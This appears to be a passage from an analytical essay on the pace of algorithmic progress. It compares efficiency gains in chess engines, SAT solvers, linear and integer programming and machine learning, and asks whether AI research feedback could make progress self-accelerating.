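By September 2026, chess had little direct role in the argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Estimating Idea Production* for the general finding that past software progress was not self-sustaining without additional feedback, and they take the figures for their own calculation from AI development. Their condition for acceleration multiplies r by two other quantities:

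r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

This calculation measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and doubling algorithmic efficiency is assumed to do the same. The calculation sets r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing have each grown about threefold a year. Under these assumptions, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each additional point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

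Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual response at 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about 4 times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was close to zero. The researchers think the reported productivity gain is probably too high, so the true response may be lower than 9%. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but they expect the response to rise as AI systems take on more of the research.

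That conclusion is sensitive to r. With the fitted chess value of 0.825, the required response would rise from 15% to about 19%. With the value of 2.4 from dividing Stockfish's growth rates, it would fall to about 6%, and the estimated 9% would be enough for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that puts algorithmic progress at 10 times a year when every stage of development is included. If staff and computing still grew threefold a year, r would be about 2.1 and the required response about 7%, which is also below 9%.

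Cunningham and colleagues estimated r by dividing growth rates, the same method that gave a misleading answer for Stockfish. The method works when growth is steady, and they justify using it by pointing to the steady pace of past algorithmic progress. This defence is reasonable, and in most of the other software fields in *Estimating Idea Production*, dividing growth rates gave a result much closer to the fuller estimate. But the data on AI are much less detailed than Stockfish's. If AI research is also benefiting from early, easy gains that won't last, this method will again make r too high.

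Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for new data, because better statistics can't recover information that nobody recorded. Ideally, a company would randomly give some research teams more staff and others more computing, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but companies could save money by assigning AI workers instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

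Fishtest's maintainers could run a small version of this experiment by randomly varying how much computing each developer receives and measuring how much additional testing speeds up progress. Because the allocation would be random, the result wouldn't depend on whether developers test more when they have promising ideas. The experiment would also help separate the contribution of computers from that of people, at least for chess.

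## Do other fields, and machine learning itself, progress as chess did?

Forecasters can compare progress in chess and other software by how long efficiency takes to double. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 gives one doubling every 1.6 years, and the growth rate in *Estimating Idea Production* gives almost the same figure. Christiano's comparison of Fritz with Stockfish 8 gives one every 3.5 years, so the pace varies by about a factor of two even within chess.

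### A race between old and new SAT solvers

The closest counterpart to Hippke's experiments comes from SAT solving. A SAT solver looks for a way to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports a contest between two imaginary teams. One team ran three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. The other ran solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 on a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

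Choosing the problems was difficult. A modern solver could solve almost every problem in a well-known set from the early 1990s in under a second, while some recent competition problems were too large for the old computer. Fichte and colleagues chose a set that old solvers could partly solve and that was still challenging for new ones. Some of the old solvers were also hard to obtain. One no longer ran on any modern system, and the source code of another seems to be lost.

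The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each team solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, though they warned that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

They also ran each group of solvers on the computer of its own era. These are the totals for three solvers, out of a possible 600:

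| | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 158 | 281 |
| 2019 computer | 240 | 573 |

Upgrading only the computer adds 82 solved problems, and upgrading only the solvers adds 123. Upgrading both adds 415, about twice the sum of the separate gains, so about half of the improvement appears only when new software runs on new hardware. Some of this may reflect how hard the chosen problems were, since the number of solved problems doesn't rise evenly with compute. But we would also expect it if programmers had adapted their solvers to larger computers. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware was partly responsible.

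*Estimating Idea Production* infers a two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the finding that software mattered at least as much as hardware with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. The figure therefore isn't evidence that software keeps pace with Moore's law. It may also be too short, because all the solvers in the contest ran on a single processor core, and individual cores improved much more slowly than whole chips. If the new computer was about 20 times faster than the old one, as another study found for similar programs over roughly the same period, an equal software gain would mean a doubling every 4.6 years.

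### Linear and integer programming

The factor of 20 comes from work on linear programming by Koch and others, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise. Linear programming finds the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost, under linear constraints. In a mixed integer program, some variables must also be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. Koch's team ran old solvers on new computers and new solvers on old ones. Over about twenty years, hardware became about 20 times faster, while software improved by a factor of 9 for linear programs and 50 for mixed integer programs. Measured in doublings, software accounted for 42% of the progress on linear programs and 57% on mixed integer programs.

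Robert Bixby, who ran the solver company Gurobi, found much faster progress. Hernandez and Brown plotted his results for 1,892 mixed integer problems, using successive versions of commercial solvers on fixed hardware. Speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of roughly 700,000 times. This was the fastest measured progress they knew of in any related field, though they noted that Bixby had an incentive to show a lot of progress. On the other hand, he stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, which made the older solvers look better than they were.

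| Software | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 32× in 8 years | 1.6 years |
| Chess, Fritz to Stockfish 8 | 50× in about 20 years | 3.5 years |
| SAT solving | Similar to hardware over 20 years | 2 years if hardware followed Moore's law, 4.6 if it gained 20× |
| Linear programming | 9× in 20 years | 6.3 years |
| Mixed integer programming, Koch | 50× in about 20 years | 3.5 years |
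| Mixed integer programming, Bixby | About 700,000× in 21 years | 1.1 years |

The two rates for mixed integer programming differ by a factor of three. Koch's team used different test problems, and their oldest solvers date from around 2001, so their comparison leaves out the progress of the 1990s. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and software since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Koch's figures for the two multiply to a thousand, the bottom of that range.

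Progress was also less smooth than a steady doubling suggests. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart of Bixby's in which one new version of a solver was almost ten times faster than the one before. Its programmers had added a set of techniques called cutting planes, and the chart labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". Mathematicians had already done much of the work, and the jump came from putting their ideas into a commercial program. Similarly, the NNUE jump in Stockfish came when its programmers adopted an idea that already worked in shogi.

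Whether software improved as much as hardware in this field depends partly on which hardware we count. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold software gain between 1991 and 2015 and a hardware gain of about 570,000-fold between 1993 and 2015, which looks like a close match. Hernandez and Brown put the gain from Moore's law over Bixby's 21 years at only about 1,500-fold. On that figure, software doubled almost twice as often as hardware.

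Grace's six areas also included Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulations. Overall, she put software's gains at 50% to 100% of hardware's. If we read that range as a ratio of doublings and assume that hardware performance doubled every two years, software performance doubled every two to four years. Most of the figures in the table are close to that range, as is the rate for chess.

### What did the other fields get for their research effort?

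A field can improve quickly because research is productive or because many more people are doing it. *Estimating Idea Production* tried to separate the two by estimating the returns to research effort, r, for four fields besides chess. It measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. It started from a broad range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37. It had only one growth rate for each field with which to narrow that range.

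| Field | Doubling time for efficiency | Median r | 90% interval | Doubling time for authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.1 years |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.5 years |
| SAT solving | 2 years (inferred) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 8.3 years |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 9.5 years |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's simpler estimates of r, which divide the growth in efficiency by the growth in the number of authors. Image recognition improved about eight times as fast as linear programming, but its research community also grew almost nine times as fast, so research productivity differed little between the two fields.

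Chess has the lowest central estimate of the five, at 0.825, but only the interval for SAT solving excludes that value. The SAT estimate depends on an assumed doubling time of two years; with 4.6 years, dividing the growth rates would give about 1.8 instead of 4.2. Because the calculation started from a median of 1, a result close to 1 may partly reflect that assumption.

### Direct estimates for machine learning

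Researchers have measured directly how fast AI software improves, so forecasters no longer need to infer it from chess. Hernandez and Brown calculated how much compute later designs needed to recognise images as well as AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks. By 2019, designs needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

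Their result is quite sensitive to the accuracy target. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through its training images and 79.1% after 90. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to 124 image recognition models, with accuracy depending on compute, data and the year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They also showed that Hernandez and Brown's method can give rates that differ by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the target is easy or hard. Early models might never reach a hard target, but they can reach an easy one with a bit more compute, which makes better algorithms seem to matter little. The level of play chosen as the target has the same effect in chess.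 *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) adds that the choice of benchmark can matter too.

For language models, the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues is roughly a factor of 3 a year. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, gives a factor of about 6 a year.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It covers models released between 2023 and 2025 and scores them on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it tracks the least training compute that had been enough to reach that level and fits a line to the decline. The compute required fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average of almost 60.

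| Estimate | Years covered | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Image recognition accuracy, from a fitted formula | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Accuracy at predicting text | 3× | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | To 2025 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 6× | 5 months |
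| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Level on an index of ten benchmarks | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |

All of these estimates are uncertain. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected the published estimates with their ranges. The estimate of 3 times a year from Ho and colleagues has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. The December 2025 paper's estimate of 6 times a year has a range of 2 to 50, depending on which family of models the calculation uses, and other methods in that paper gave 10 and 20 times a year. Anson Ho, who worked on both papers and wrote the Epoch AI article, gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

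### Why the newer estimates are higher

Part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of progress. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The newer estimates also include some gains from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason before answering. The estimates leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

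Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests. A model that matches an older one's score using a tenth of the compute may not match it in ordinary use.

MIRI's figure is especially high because it measures catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can reach a level that someone has already reached. These developers know the level is possible, may know how it was reached, and can train a small model on the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Catch-up is the right measure for predicting how soon a dangerous capability will take little compute to copy, but it is less useful for predicting how fast the most advanced models will improve, because their developers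 have no better model to copy.

The annual gains behind MIRI's average vary enormously, with a factor of 2 at one level of the index and about 30,000 at another. A reader of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the full version of the post, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell from 57 to 44, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still considered the method unreliable, but predicted that the compute needed to reach one level would fall about 13-fold in the following year. The analyst expected a factor of about 20 overall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the likely pace.

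The statistical methods have weaknesses too. Ho and colleagues assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make their estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months, but one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is based on the price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them.

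### Would chess have predicted these rates?

Suppose a forecaster in 2013 had assumed that AI would follow Grace's rough even split between hardware and software in chess. With hardware doubling every 18 to 24 months, the forecaster would have predicted that AI software would become 45 to 160 times more efficient by 2024. Ho and colleagues found a gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues put at about 22,000 times. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of at least 100. Even the faster chess rate of one doubling every 1.6 years, which nobody could have known in 2013, gives a gain of only about 120 times over eleven years.

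The rule that software matches hardware has held up better as a claim about each one's share of total progress. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms and more compute were about equally important overall, though the algorithms' share ranged from 41% to 71% when they compared AlexNet with four later models. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues attribute more than four orders of magnitude of improvement to algorithms and seven to compute, so the algorithms' share is a little under 40%.

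But the shares stayed close to half because AI software and compute both grew much faster than Moore's law, which chess would not have suggested. Compute grew that fast because developers greatly increased their spending, whereas spending on chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue. A forecaster who had expected both software and compute to double every two years would have been roughly right about the split but badly wrong about the amount of progress.

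### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The team predicted a total gain of 21.7-fold by multiplying the separate gains, including the Transformer's gain over an older type of network, the LSTM. When they tested all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold, because some of the improvements overlapped.

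These experiments used small models, so the team next checked whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target in text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extended the trend to the much larger training runs of 2023, where an LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as a Transformer, even one with the components and training practices of the Transformer's early years.

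A second change mattered more at large scale. In 2022, developers learned that they had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this contributed a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute, while all the other improvements contributed only 2.6. The combined gain was a factor of 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale accounted for 88% of it, measured in doublings.

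The algorithms textbook compares an old program that needs N² steps to process N items with a new one that needs 1,000 × N. With 1,000 items they are equally fast, but with a million items the new program is 1,000 times faster. If people process more items over the following decade, the new program's measured advantage grows even though nobody has improved it. Some of the measured progress in language models may likewise come from running a few good ideas on ever more compute.

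Progress was much less on small computers. For training runs of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give. So the 2013 forecast from chess would have been slightly too high for someone training small models and far too low for the leading developers.

This closely resembles the adaptation to larger computers that Christiano wanted to measure in chess, and the extra gain in SAT solving when new solvers ran on a new computer. In all three fields, running the newest software on an old machine would give only part of the measured gain. Researchers with little compute may not notice the best ideas, because an idea that works well at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

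The 88% figure is uncertain, however. Epoch AI points out that the experiments only went up to around 10^17 to 10^18 operations, while the conclusions concern runs at least 10,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends is 25% larger or smaller. But hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow their gap with Transformers.

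The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which Ho considers a major source of progress. He notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, a pattern that better data explains more easily than scale-dependent gains do. If data is the main cause, much of this progress could continue even if the stock of computers stopped growing.

### Fields chosen because they improved

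Chess, SAT solving and integer programming have long records, agreed tests and people motivated to track results. This makes them easy to study and probably also makes them improve faster than other software. Grace warned readers to treat her estimates as optimistic for this reason. People hear more about problems where progress is fast, researchers can more easily improve what they can measure well, and those who report progress may want it to look impressive.

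A broader survey suggests she was right to worry. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Sherry and Thompson collected algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, without limiting themselves to well-known successes. About half of the families of algorithms had seen little or no improvement. Ho and colleagues report that between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware for problems with a million items. A forecaster who looked only at famous fields would wrongly conclude that software usually keeps up with hardware.

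Selection also weakens Christiano's case for learning about neural networks from older fields. He argued that similar returns in several fields would suggest similar returns in a new one. This reasoning is sound if the fields are a fair sample, but if researchers picked them because they had improved, their similarity is partly a result of that choice. The fields are also only loosely similar, with central estimates of r from 0.8 to 3.5 and doubling times from 13 months to more than six years.

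The selection may matter less for AI than for software in general, because AI is also a favoured field, with many tests, many researchers and a lot of money. But AI forecasters have their own selection problem, because most of their measurements start in 2012, with the success of AlexNet, and follow the methods that turned out to work. Nobody knew in 2013 which methods those would be, and an average that included the abandoned ones would show slower progress.
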